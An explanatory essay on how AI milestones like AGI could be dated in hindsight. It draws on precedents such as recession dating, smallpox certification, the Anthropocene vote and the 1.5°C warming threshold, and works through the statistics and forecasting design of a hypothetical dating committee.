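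Companies also judge when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Aguilera Briones compares how OpenAI and Anthropic do this. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also decides for itself, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes to its policy, and says it wants independent external review. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic went further, because outsiders reached their own view of whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, though they could not publish most of their best evidence.

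### An institute to search for AGI

No prominent proposal for judging AI milestones seems to be modeled on the recession committee. Advocates of new AI institutions have more often looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Castro rejects both models in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, arguing that research on AGI is much less mature than climate science, so a similar panel would struggle to give clear advice, and that a nuclear-style agency would invite heavy restrictions on a technology that might never exist.

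Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, prefers the SETI Institute, founded in 1984 to search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A similar institute for AGI would try to get researchers to agree on:

- what the signs of AGI are and how to test for them
- what levels of AGI to distinguish
- what researchers should do if they find it

Companies and universities could voluntarily report their results. The institute would collect evidence from around the world, including from whistleblowers who thought their employer was hiding something. Castro hopes the United States and China could work together on it despite their rivalry, since both would want to know whether AGI existed.

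The proposal has two advantages over the OpenAI–Microsoft panel. The institute could investigate without waiting for a company to make a claim, and it would agree on tests beforehand. Its purpose would be to give warning rather than to date milestones in hindsight, but its archive of results would be very useful to anyone who later wanted to date AGI.

The comparison with extraterrestrials is weaker on what counts as a discovery. Astronomers who detect a signal can check it with other telescopes, but AI researchers can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, as they did over Astra. The institute would also depend on voluntary reports from companies with commercial reasons to withhold them. Castro thought AGI might remain a "perpetual mirage" and assumed there would be plenty of time to develop the tests.

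### A procedure for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones, a researcher in Mexico, starts from the disagreement about definitions. The framework is called DAF-AGI, short for Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI. It assesses whether a definition is fit for settling public claims, and leaves open whether any system is AGI. The user scores a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria and gives a written reason for each score:

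1. **Testability:** could competent people run a test and agree on the result?
2. **Generality:** must the system succeed across a range of fields fixed in advance, or in conditions it was not prepared for?
3. **Autonomy:** is it clear whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
4. **Standard:** is it clear whom or what the system has to match?
5. **Stability:** does the rule mean the same thing over time, with any changes recorded and applied only to later results?

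The user then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not combine the scores into a total, because a strong score on one criterion could hide a serious weakness on another.

Aguilera Briones tested each type of definition on a common claim in public debate, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The table shows how each type scored on the criteria above, in the same order, and what it implies about the claim given evidence from 2024 and 2025.

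| Type of definition | Scores | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial, low, low, low, low | Yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks |
| Economic, as in OpenAI's charter | Partial on all five | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers |
| Levels of AGI | Partial, high, high, partial, partial | No; the systems are only "Emerging" |
| Matching an educated adult across ten mental abilities | High, high, partial, high, partial | No; abilities are too uneven |
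| Efficiency at learning new skills | High, high, partial, high, partial | No; poor results on unfamiliar puzzles |

A sixth position holds that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, and so gives no answer.

The claim sounds stronger than it is because "a well-educated adult" can set two very different standards. A system could beat such a person at many selected tasks, or it could match them across every major mental ability. The systems tested fell well short of the second standard, notably in storing long-term memories. A defender of the claim could reply that this standard is needlessly strict for a system that already does most of what educated adults are paid to do. Aguilera Briones accepts that this is a reasonable argument, but points out that it is an argument for choosing a particular definition, and thinks people should make it openly.

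Some of the evidence is already out of date. The learning-efficiency verdict relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 Astra, in its best setup, solved nearly all the puzzles in that test's successor, and ARC Prize still declined to call the system AGI. This casts doubt on the high score for testability, because even though the puzzles have clear right answers, solving nearly all of them did not settle whether the system met the definition they were meant to represent.

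Nobody else has yet shown that the framework gives consistent results. Aguilera Briones acknowledges choosing the definitions, scoring them alone, writing the test claim and having a professional interest in seeing the framework adopted. Independent scorers might disagree about what counts as "partial". The framework is also built for yes-or-no claims and has no step for finding a date. Aguilera Briones expects that someone interested in forecasting would weigh the criteria differently.

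Aguilera Briones is most concerned about countries that have to use definitions written elsewhere. OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their clause when it stopped suiting them, and did so twice in seven years. A government that adopted a company's definition of AGI in its own laws would have no say when the company changed it. Aguilera Briones thinks each country needs enough expertise to challenge a borrowed definition and refuse changes to it, but does not want every country to write its own.

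The recession committee would get mixed marks under this framework. Its definition has no numerical thresholds, so it would probably score only "partial" on testability, and the weight the committee gives each indicator has varied from one recession to the next. The same committee applies the definition and can change its own dates, with no formal appeal. In its favor, its members have no obvious financial stake in the answer, and anyone can check their reasoning against public data. People accept a somewhat vague definition because they trust the members who apply it. A new AI body would not start with that trust, so it would need more exact criteria than the committee has ever used.

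## How have one-time events been dated in hindsight?

Researchers and official bodies have tried to date several events that, unlike recessions, happen only once, with very different results. Economic historians have argued for decades about when the industrial revolution began. The World Health Organization (WHO) certified the end of smallpox about two years after the last natural case. Geologists voted against a formal start date for the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch of human influence on the planet. Climate scientists have defined when global warming reaches 1.5°C, but under their definition they can identify the date only about ten years later.

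### When did the industrial revolution begin?

No committee has ever had the job of dating the industrial revolution. Its date depends on estimates of economic growth, which historians piece together from incomplete records and keep revising. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published an influential set for Britain in 1962, but later researchers found that the price index used to adjust incomes for inflation was unsuitable. *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 1985) concluded that growth between the 1780s and the 1820s was considerably slower than people had thought. C. Knick Harley had also lowered the estimates.

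Slower growth during the industrial revolution implies that growth started earlier. Suppose historians know the economy's size at the end of a fifty-year period. If it grew by 2% a year, it started at 37% of its final size, but if it grew by 1%, it started at 61%. Britain must then have been richer in the mid-eighteenth century than Deane and Cole's figures implied, so more of its growth must have happened before then.

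The estimates have kept changing. New evidence on employment showed that Britain already had many more industrial workers in the mid-eighteenth century than researchers assumed in their 1980s revisions. Crafts therefore found that output per industrial worker started lower and then grew faster than they had estimated, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Other researchers date the start of growth much earlier. One group sees Western Europe pulling ahead from about 1500, and another finds that British output per person grew slowly from 1270 onward.

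Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for the date when English productivity started to rise. They could not read it directly from wages, because plagues made labor scarce and pushed wages up even when nobody worked more productively. Their simplest model separates the two effects:

w(t) = φ + a(t) − α × l(t)

Here w, a and l are the logarithms of real wages, productivity and population, and φ is a constant. α measures how strongly a larger population lowers wages when the amount of land is fixed. They estimated α at 0.70 from the change in wages and population across the Black Death. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, which by this formula would raise wages by about 62% if productivity stayed the same.

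By 1630 England's population had recovered and its wages had fallen, both to almost exactly their levels in 1300, so productivity could hardly have grown in between. After 1630, wages were increasingly higher than the size of the population would predict. In the model, this gap is explained by rising productivity.

The most likely decade for the start of growth is the 1600s, but the date is uncertain. The simple model gives a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. Bouscasse and colleagues write "1600" for simplicity, and it is also the most likely date in their more elaborate models.

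They assumed, rather than estimated, that the later acceleration, usually called the industrial revolution, began in 1810. They did estimate how much faster productivity grew afterwards, but that estimate depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Productivity growth per decade, from 1600 to the early 1800s | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 3% | 16% |
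| With land also becoming less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the version in the last row. Steam power let people produce energy from coal instead of from land that fed workers and animals, so population growth lowered wages less than before. They count this as a change in the structure of the economy. Counting it as productivity would make the revolution look far more dramatic in the same data.

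The date of the later break also changed between drafts. The 2021 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put it at 1810. The draft by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) had growth speeding up from 1770, and their 2024 revision returned to 1810. Every draft and the journal article, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), put the start of growth at 1600.

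In the preferred model, productivity growth rose from about 0.2% a year to 0.5%. If that growth had fluctuated as much as US GDP growth does today, an observer with perfect quarterly statistics would have needed almost 130 years to confirm the change. Total output accelerated more than productivity, so the Industrial Revolution was easier to notice than this suggests. Still, estimates of when growth began range from the Middle Ages to about 1800, depending on the evidence and the definition. Transformative AI takes its name from a comparison with this revolution.

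### Certifying the end of smallpox

Smallpox was much easier to date, mainly because of its biology. The virus had no animal host, infected people nearly always became visibly ill, and nobody carried it for years without symptoms. WHO could therefore define eradication as the end of clinical illness caused by the virus. The definition did not require destroying every laboratory stock, which some experts wanted but nobody could have verified.

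A WHO scientific group set the waiting period for declaring smallpox eradicated in 1967, ten years before anyone needed it worldwide. At least two years had to pass after the last known case, with surveillance good enough to find any others. The group chose two years arbitrarily and without much discussion, according to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in a history of the campaign. An earlier definition had used three years, probably borrowed from the malaria program.

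Two years turned out to be cautious. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. WHO's smallpox unit came to believe that one year would be enough in countries with active surveillance, but it kept the two-year rule to be doubly sure.

To establish that a country was free of smallpox, WHO asked whether local health workers would have found a case if there had been one, since inspectors could not examine everyone. National authorities wrote detailed reports on their surveillance, and international commissions then checked the reports in person. Commission members chose which villages and clinics to visit, concentrating on places with poor records or unusual risks, and typically traveled for one to three weeks. In all, 76 experts from 48 countries served on these commissions.

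The amount of evidence WHO required depended on the risk. Most countries where smallpox had been endemic since 1967 received a full commission. Selected experts visited some other countries with weak surveillance or infected neighbors, and others sent detailed reports. Every country that a commission had not already certified had to provide at least a signed statement that it had been free of smallpox for two years. In 1978 WHO also offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case that had spread from one person to another.

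WHO kept its own staff from making the final judgment because they had an interest in declaring smallpox eradicated. Many people had doubted throughout the campaign that eradication was possible, and governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed the result. The commissions' members came from outside WHO and, with few exceptions, from outside the countries under review. In 1978 a Global Commission of senior scientists and health administrators took charge of the worldwide decision.

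The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Another outbreak, in Birmingham, England, in August and September 1978, was linked to a university laboratory that worked with the virus. The rules already excluded imported cases that had been contained, and the Global Commission treated Birmingham the same way. If it had counted the outbreak, the two-year wait before certification would have restarted and lasted until September 1980.

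The Global Commission certified the eradication of smallpox on December 9, 1979, about 26 months after the last natural case. That is longer than the NBER committee has ever taken to announce a turning point. The World Health Assembly, representing 155 member states, accepted the conclusion unanimously in May 1980.

The 1977 date for the end of smallpox worldwide has held, even though some of the evidence behind it was wrong. China was believed to have been free of smallpox since about 1960, but in 1984 WHO learned of outbreaks there in the mid-1960s, caused by variolation, an old method of inoculation with live smallpox. This changed the history of smallpox in China but not the worldwide date, because the disease had persisted later elsewhere.

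### Geologists decline to date the Anthropocene

Geologists have a standing procedure for adding units to the official geological timescale. They define a unit's base by a marker at one point in a sequence of rock or sediment, which gives the unit a single starting time worldwide. In 2009 the subcommission responsible for the most recent part of the timescale set up a working group on the Anthropocene, a term the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen had proposed a few years earlier.

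In October 2023, the group submitted its proposal for a new epoch beginning around 1950, when many signs of human impact increased sharply. Sediment from Crawford Lake in Ontario would serve as the marker. The subcommission rejected the proposal in March 2024 by 12 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions.

*The Anthropocene*, an account by the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), gives the main objections to starting an Anthropocene epoch around 1950. Farming, the colonization of the Americas and the industrial revolution had changed the environment long before then. An epoch shorter than a human lifetime would not fit well among units that span thousands or millions of years. Finally, human effects reached different places at different times, so no single date could mark their beginning everywhere.

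Some critics preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", like the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago. Geologists recognize the rise of oxygen as a great transformation without making it a formal unit of the timescale. A person can therefore accept all the working group's findings about human influence and still see no need for an official start date.

The subcommission's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, and a vice-chair objected to the vote, saying that members had had too little time for discussion and that information had been left out. Zalasiewicz had once led the working group, and both had stepped back from running the discussion because of a possible conflict of interest. After The New York Times reported the result, the chair and a vice-chair issued a statement about the "alleged" vote, which Clifford (2024) reproduced.

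The working group also complained of procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counterarguments, according to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*. But the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), the subcommission's parent body, upheld the result, as did 15 of its 17 subcommission chairs. In a joint statement, IUGS and ICS approved the vote and said they expected people to keep using the term "Anthropocene" informally.

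The ballot combined several questions. A geologist who wanted an Anthropocene epoch but thought it began with the industrial revolution and one who wanted no epoch at all would both have had reason to vote against the proposal. The 12 votes against therefore don't show how many members thought the concept had no valid starting point. The recession committee avoids this confusion by first deciding that a recession happened and then choosing the month.

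### Ten years late for 1.5°C

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. They did not specify how to tell when the world had passed that level, and Scientific American has pointed out that no official metric exists. A single hot year is not enough to show that it has, because natural fluctuations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can push the temperature above the long-term trend.

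The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates the crossing of a global warming threshold to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average warming reaches it. Averaging smooths out short-term temperature fluctuations, but nobody can calculate the average until ten years after the crossing. By this method, the world passed 1.0°C of warming in 2011, but scientists could not confirm it until 2021.

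In 2023 Betts, Belcher and colleagues, in *Approaching 1.5°C*, proposed replacing the missing ten years with a forecast. If T is the observed temperature above the pre-industrial average and F is the forecast, the warming level at the end of year t is:

W(t) = [T(t−9) + … + T(t) + F(t+1) + … + F(t+10)] / 20

They wanted a measure that worked immediately but stayed close to the IPCC's definition, so that changing the method would not make warming seem to arrive earlier or later than predicted. They estimated warming of 1.26°C for 2022, with a range of 1.13°C to 1.43°C, according to the University of Exeter. They also used data up to 2022 to compare the dates that different methods gave for earlier thresholds.

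| Method | Passed 0.5°C | Passed 1.0°C | Passed 1.2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year average of observations | 1985, confirmed in 1995 | 2011, confirmed in 2021 | Not yet known |
| 10-year average of observations | 1983, confirmed in 1988 | 2012, confirmed in 2017 | Not yet known |
| End of a 30-year trend line | 1988 | 2013 | 2022 |
| Estimate of human-caused warming | 1982 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Proposed method, with an international forecast | 1988 | 2011 | 2018 |
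| Proposed method, with UK projections | Not available | 2014 | 2020 |

The methods agree to within a few years, but the proposed method's date for 1.2°C varies with the forecast it uses. A date based on a forecast would in effect be provisional, like Japan's first announcement of a peak, and observations could replace the forecast ten years later.

Betts and colleagues asked the IPCC to address how to measure 1.5°C of warming in a special report, according to the University of Leeds' *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming*. Three years later, scientists were still using several definitions. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update, emphasizes human-caused warming, which leaves out natural fluctuations. Forster, Walsh and colleagues put this warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C a decade, so they expect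 it to reach 1.5°C around 2030.

Estimating that date requires a very precise measurement, because an error of 0.1°C moves the crossing by almost four years at the current rate of warming. Forster and colleagues' likely range for 2025 runs from 1.1°C to 1.7°C. Taken at face value, the ends of that range would put the crossing in about 2018 or about 2040. The IPCC's 2018 estimate of human-caused warming in 2017 was 1.0°C, but with newer data and methods the figure for the same year is 1.12°C. A revision of that size can move the estimated crossing by years.

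Recent temperatures make the choice of definition more pressing. The years 2023 to 2025 were the first three-year period whose average reached 1.5°C, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) put the average for January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C. After a record October, the European Union's climate service considered 2026 virtually certain to be the second calendar year above 1.5°C, following 2024 (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026).

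These short averages are useful evidence but do not establish that the world has passed the Paris threshold. *A year above 1.5 °C* (Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler) found that, without very stringent emissions cuts, the first year above 1.5°C falls within the first 20-year period that averages 1.5°C. Since 2024 was the first such year, the midpoint of that period should come by about 2034. That gives a likely latest date for the crossing well before anyone can calculate the 20-year average.

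### Why smallpox got a date

| Event | Who decides | Rule | Time to an answer | Has the answer held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the industrial revolution | Individual researchers | None agreed | Still open | No; estimates keep changing |
| End of smallpox | Global Commission, then the World Health Assembly | Two years without a natural case, under effective surveillance | 26 months to certification | Yes |
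| Start of the Anthropocene | ICS subcommission, subject to approval | A physical marker and a vote | About 15 years from the working group's creation to the vote | The rejection has held, but there is no official date |
| Reaching 1.5°C | Nobody officially | Several; the IPCC uses the middle of a 20-year average | About ten years after the crossing | No confirmed crossing yet |

The smallpox campaign had an observable end state. A single natural case anywhere would have disproved eradication, and the reward gave people a reason to report one. Temperature is also observable, and thermometers are more precise than most measures of AI, but nothing visibly changes when a slowly rising average crosses 1.5°C. The start of the industrial revolution is even harder to date, because it depends on finding a change in growth that might shift to another date or disappear with better records.

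WHO's rule worked well, although the group that wrote it had no strong reason for choosing two years over one or three. It mattered more that the wait was long enough and that WHO set it before the last case. Imported cases were also already excluded before Birmingham, so the commission did not have to invent an exception when the certification date was at stake. By contrast, governments chose 1.5°C without choosing how to measure it, and scientists now have to recommend a measure when they can already see which ones would give an earlier date.

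Geologists had a detailed procedure, fixed beforehand, and a large body of evidence for dating the start of the Anthropocene. These were not enough, because many geologists doubted that a gradual and uneven change should have one formal start. Governments, by contrast, wanted a single answer on whether smallpox had been eradicated, so that they could stop vaccinating and drop vaccination requirements for travelers. Historians have no such need to agree on when the industrial revolution began, and can use different dates for different questions.

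Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, and smallpox had unusually favorable biology as well as a well-run certification program. The subcommission's vote against the Anthropocene proposal didn't help anyone who needed a date, but it was reasonable, because approving 1950 would have given the epoch an official date that many specialists thought was wrong.

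## How would a dating committee for AI work?

Nobody has set up a body like this, so any test of the idea has to start from invented rules. Suppose a group of universities appoints an AI committee of nine economists, statisticians, historians of technology and specialists in testing AI systems. None of them may work for an AI company or own shares in one.

The AI committee's only job is to find the year a milestone happened. It does not certify companies' claims, so an announcement that a company has reached AGI neither starts an inquiry nor counts as evidence. If a rival reached AGI two years earlier without announcing it, the committee can still choose the earlier year.

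### Four milestones and three criteria

The NBER judges recessions by depth, diffusion and duration, and all three can be restated for AI.

| Milestone | Depth | Diffusion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | Average growth of real output rises by at least three percentage points | Several large economies and most industries | Outlasts any rebound from a slump |
| Expert-level remote work | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at no more than five times the human cost | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Results hold in new tests a year later |
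| All jobs could be automated | Machines do the job better and more cheaply than people | Every occupation tested, including physical ones | Results hold in new tests a year later |
| All jobs have been automated | Paid human work per adult falls to 1% of its 2025 level, and output does not fall | Every major group of occupations | Three years |

The second milestone is the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI with a plainer name. The automated coder is not on the list because it depends on a choice that no company faces. AI research at twice its former speed is also not on the list, because the AI committee would have to rule on causes and rely on private data to date it.

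Faster growth covers only the measurable part of transformative AI. The AI committee would date the acceleration and leave others to argue whether AI caused it. The committee would also miss a technology that changed daily life completely but hardly affected output.

The three-point requirement is meant to exclude decades of good but ordinary growth. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), US productivity growth since the Second World War has switched between trends of about 1.3% and 3.0% a year. Most offices got the internet during the fast period from 1997 to 2004, but few people would compare that period to the industrial revolution. The milestone uses total output because output per hour loses its meaning as hours of human work approach zero.

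As at the NBER, strength on one criterion can partly make up for weakness on another. A single year of 30% growth might be enough if it did not follow a slump, even though one year is normally too short.

### What it would publish

The AI committee may consider any evidence but must be able to justify each date with public data. For growth, that data includes GDP, GDI, industrial production and productivity measures. For milestones in what machines can do, it needs test results on models that companies have preserved, along with the cost of running those models. The committee gives no indicator a fixed weight, but it could publish rough weights in advance, as Romer and Romer suggest for recessions.

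Every January it issues a statement on each milestone, with one of three answers:

- **A date.** The first date is provisional. Five years later the AI committee confirms or replaces it, and after that it changes the date only to correct a serious error.
- **Not yet.** The statement also gives the probability that the milestone has already happened, and the latest year by which the AI committee is confident it had not.
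- **No single date.** The change clearly happened, but after five years of further evidence the plausible dates still span more than a decade.

The yearly "not yet" avoids the ambiguity of the NBER committee's silence between turning points. Forecasters would draw very different conclusions from a "not yet" with a probability of 2% than from one with 60%.

In 2026 the committee would not yet have declared faster growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a two-regime model to estimate the chance that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025. The estimate was 57% based on output per hour, but 21% based on total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labor and capital together. Businesses had invested heavily in AI equipment, which raises output per hour even if the economy uses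 labor and capital no more efficiently overall. A fixed rule that averaged the two estimates would give 39% and hide this reason for the difference. Even a confirmed switch to the high-growth trend would fall short of the three points required.

A "not yet" can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. The San Francisco Fed also ran its model on data that stopped in 1997, when the 1990s surge had already begun. The probabilities were rising but far from conclusive. The test used revised figures, so it understated how uncertain the picture was at the time.

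Revisions would probably move provisional dates earlier. When researchers reran the Cleveland Fed model on the data available each year after the shifts of 1997 and 2005, the estimated start of each shift tended to move earlier as evidence accumulated. Before announcing a provisional date, the AI committee should therefore ask whether the change had begun before it became visible.

### How long faster growth takes to confirm

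Suppose growth used to average m₀ a year and now averages m₁, and single years vary around the average with a standard deviation of s. Let f₀ and f₁ be the heights of the old and new bell curves at this year's growth rate, x. The year then adds this much evidence that the change has happened:

e(x) = ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)] = (m₁ − m₀) × [x − (m₀ + m₁)/2] / s²

If average growth rises from 2% to 5% and s is 2 points, a year of 5% growth adds 1.125 units of evidence. A year of 3% growth subtracts 0.375, because it fits the old average better than the new one. Once the change has happened, the average gain per year is:

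D = (m₁ − m₀)² / (2s²)

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for spotting changes as they happen, explains that the average delay is roughly the evidence required divided by D.

How much evidence the AI committee needs depends on how doubtful it is at first and how sure it wants to be. A probability p corresponds to log odds of ln[p/(1 − p)], and evidence adds directly to log odds. The log odds are −4.60 for a probability of 1% and 2.94 for 95%, so moving from 1% to 95% takes about 7.5 units of evidence.

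| Average growth, with s = 2 points | Evidence per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 3% | 0.125 | 60 years |
| From 2% to 4% | 0.5 | 15 years |
| From 2% to 5% | 1.125 | 6.7 years |
| From 2% to 10% | 8 | 0.9 years |

If growth doubled from 2% to 4%, it would transform living standards within a generation, but a committee relying only on annual growth figures would need about fifteen years of data to confirm the change. It could confirm growth of 10% after about one year of data.

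These waits are averages. For the rise to 5%, the standard deviation is about three and a half years, so the AI committee could easily reach 95% confidence in four years or in ten. If members start with a probability of 10% because they already expect AI to raise growth, the average wait falls to 4.6 years. If they start at 1% but require 99% confidence, it rises to 8.2 years.

Testing whether growth is two standard errors above its old average is quicker, because passing takes only about 2 units of evidence. But 2 units would raise a probability of 1% to just 7%, so someone who thought a growth explosion very unlikely should still think so.

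A lower bar also causes false alarms. In a simulated example, Xie and colleagues shifted an average slightly at observation 500, and their alarm went off 60 observations later. With half the threshold, the alarm would have detected the shift sooner, but it would also have gone off at observation 112, before the average had changed.

The formula assumes that the AI committee knows both averages and that each year is independent of the last. Neither is true in practice, so the real wait would usually be longer.

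Using several indicators can make the delay much shorter. For a rise from 1.3% to 3.0% with the same noise, the formula gives a delay of about 21 years. The Cleveland Fed model detected shifts of that size within about two years by combining productivity with wages and consumption, which tend to follow the same long-run trend. Kahn and Rich, who developed the model, found in *Tracking the new economy* (2007) that productivity data alone gave insufficient evidence of a change.

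That record is encouraging but overstates the method's reliability. Kahn and Rich built the model after the 1990s shift was well known, and it has also produced false signals, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession. Data revisions can also change its estimates. In August 2024 the model still showed slow growth, but by November, after the government had revised its figures going back to 2018, the probability of the fast trend was 41%.

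### Finding the year

Being sure that growth has risen is different from knowing when it rose. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, treats the two as separate statistical problems. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, derived how wide the range of plausible dates should be. With 95% confidence and a long record on both sides of the change, its average length is roughly:

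12 × s² / (m₁ − m₀)²

With s at 2 points, the range is about five years for a rise from 2% to 5% and about nine months for a rise from 2% to 10%. An older, widely used method replaces the 12 with 22, which gives ranges of about ten years and 18 months respectively. More frequent data do not shorten the range in calendar time, because monthly figures are noisier than annual ones.

The choice of method can change the estimated date substantially. Growth in US output became much steadier in the 1980s. Eo and Morley dated that change to between late 1981 and early 1986, while a competing method applied to the same data gave a range from early 1969 to early 1984. Under the rule on ranges longer than a decade, the second result would have led to "no single date". The AI committee would therefore have to choose its method before seeing the dates each method gives.

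A second indicator also helps here, halving the range if it changes at the same time as the first, by as much relative to its noise, and if the noise in the two is unrelated. In practice the gain is smaller, because noise usually moves output and consumption in the same direction in the same year.

### Running the design on full automation

The milestones about jobs need tests and employment data, so the waiting-time formula does not apply to them. To find out whether machines could do every job, the AI committee draws 200 occupations at random and commissions trials of machines against skilled workers. If the machines win all 200, the committee can be 95% confident that they would win in at least 98.5% of occupations. It can't be sure about every occupation without testing them all.

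The sample has to come from an up-to-date list of jobs. If people displaced from old jobs have moved into new ones that machines do badly, a list from 2025 would omit those jobs and lead the committee to the wrong answer. The trials must also use working machines, because the committee can't test machines that only "could be built" to do a job, the wording used in some surveys.

Here is an invented history:

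| Year | Evidence | "Could be automated" | "Have been automated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Machines win in 190 of 200 occupations | Not yet | Not yet |
| 2044 | Machines win in all 200; human work is at 60% of its 2025 level | Not yet, pending new tests | Not yet |
| 2045 | New tests confirm the result | Provisional date: 2044 | Not yet |
| 2050 | Tests of preserved machines show that they could already do all 200 jobs in 2043 | Final date: 2043 | Not yet |
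| 2058 | Human work falls to 1% of its 2025 level | 2043 | Not yet, pending three years of data |
| 2061 | Human work has stayed below 1% | 2043 | Provisional date: 2058 |

Someone who predicted full automation by 2050 would be right about the first milestone and wrong about the second. The fifteen-year gap is hypothetical, but not unreasonably long. The information technology revolution began in the 1970s, and according to the Cleveland Fed, faster productivity growth did not follow until the late 1990s. The precedent is loose because early computers could not do most of the work that later ones did, so part of the delay came from waiting for better machines.

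To make revisions like the move from 2044 to 2043, the AI committee would need a rule about which tools its tests allow. Engineers often find better ways to use an old model. If a 2041 model can do all 200 jobs with software written in 2049, it is misleading to conclude that machines could do those jobs in 2041. The tests should allow only the tools that were available at the time.

The date of the second milestone depends heavily on the 1% allowance. Some people will probably always pay for a human priest, athlete or babysitter, whatever machines can do. If the rule required every job to disappear, the AI committee might not declare the milestone reached until centuries after almost everyone had stopped working. Raising the allowance to 5% could bring the date forward by years, so people should debate the number before the event.

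### Two deadlines for a forecasting question

Metaculus tells its question writers to ask about well-defined facts rather than matters of opinion. For example, it prefers asking what score the United States will get in a published report on freedom to asking when the country will collapse. The score still depends on judgment, but an outside organization makes that judgment and publishes it. A dating committee could do the same for AI milestones, as long as the question also covers what happens if the committee is slow.

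A question about faster growth in the United States could have these terms:

- **Event deadline:** growth must have risen by at least three points by December 31, 2035.
- **Ruling deadline:** the AI committee has until December 31, 2047 to decide.
- **Which date counts:** the first provisional date, even if the final date differs.
- **Fallback:** without a ruling by 2047, the answer is yes if growth from 2036 to 2045 averaged at least three points more than from 2010 to 2019, and no otherwise.

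The waiting-time calculation supports leaving twelve years between the two deadlines, although some recession contracts leave only weeks. If growth rises from 2% to 5%, the AI committee has roughly a 90% chance of confirming the increase within twelve years, but only about a 30% chance within five. The fallback is cruder than a ruling because it ignores diffusion and other countries, but anyone could apply it.

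Suppose growth rises to 5% at the start of 2034. On average, the AI committee would reach 95% confidence late in 2040 and announce a provisional date in 2041. A forecaster who gave the event a 70% chance in 2027 would wait fourteen years for a score. The Brier rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect and this forecaster would score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If growth had stayed at 2%, the score would be 0.49, but the committee would need some years of data after 2035 to rule out a late change.

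How long the AI committee takes to rule depends on what happens, so a fair ranking of forecasters has to wait until all the questions have answers. If growth jumped to 10% in 2034, the committee would probably rule in early 2035, before the event deadline. Suppose a forecasting site had a hundred such questions about different countries and published a ranking in 2036. The ranking would include the dramatic successes but almost none of the modest changes or failures, so the people who had predicted the most growth would look best.

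Forecasters could get earlier feedback by predicting what probability the AI committee will publish in, say, January 2030. But that changes what they are predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and initially reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who was certain that exactly 25 of 100 panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even though they saw no chance of a majority for "rapid".

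In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that can be scored. Comparing the two kinds of answer would show how much people's forecasts reflect their views of AI and how much they reflect their views of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute maintained that its main findings were unaffected, but readers discussing its *Introducing LEAP* noted that it had corrected the wording of its report. Surveys about an AI committee should likewise pair direct questions about probability with questions that can be scored.

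### Objections

A date that arrives seven years late can't help anyone prepare for the change, but officials do not have to wait for one. The slowdown in US productivity in 1973 "went unrecognized for many years", according to the New York Fed, and many economists think the delay contributed to that decade's inflation. In the 1990s, by contrast, the Federal Reserve held off raising interest rates because it saw signs of faster technological progress, well before the shift was certain. The AI committee's yearly probabilities could help with decisions like that. The committee's dates would be more useful for finding out which early signs had been reliable, much as economists use the NBER's dates to test recession rules.

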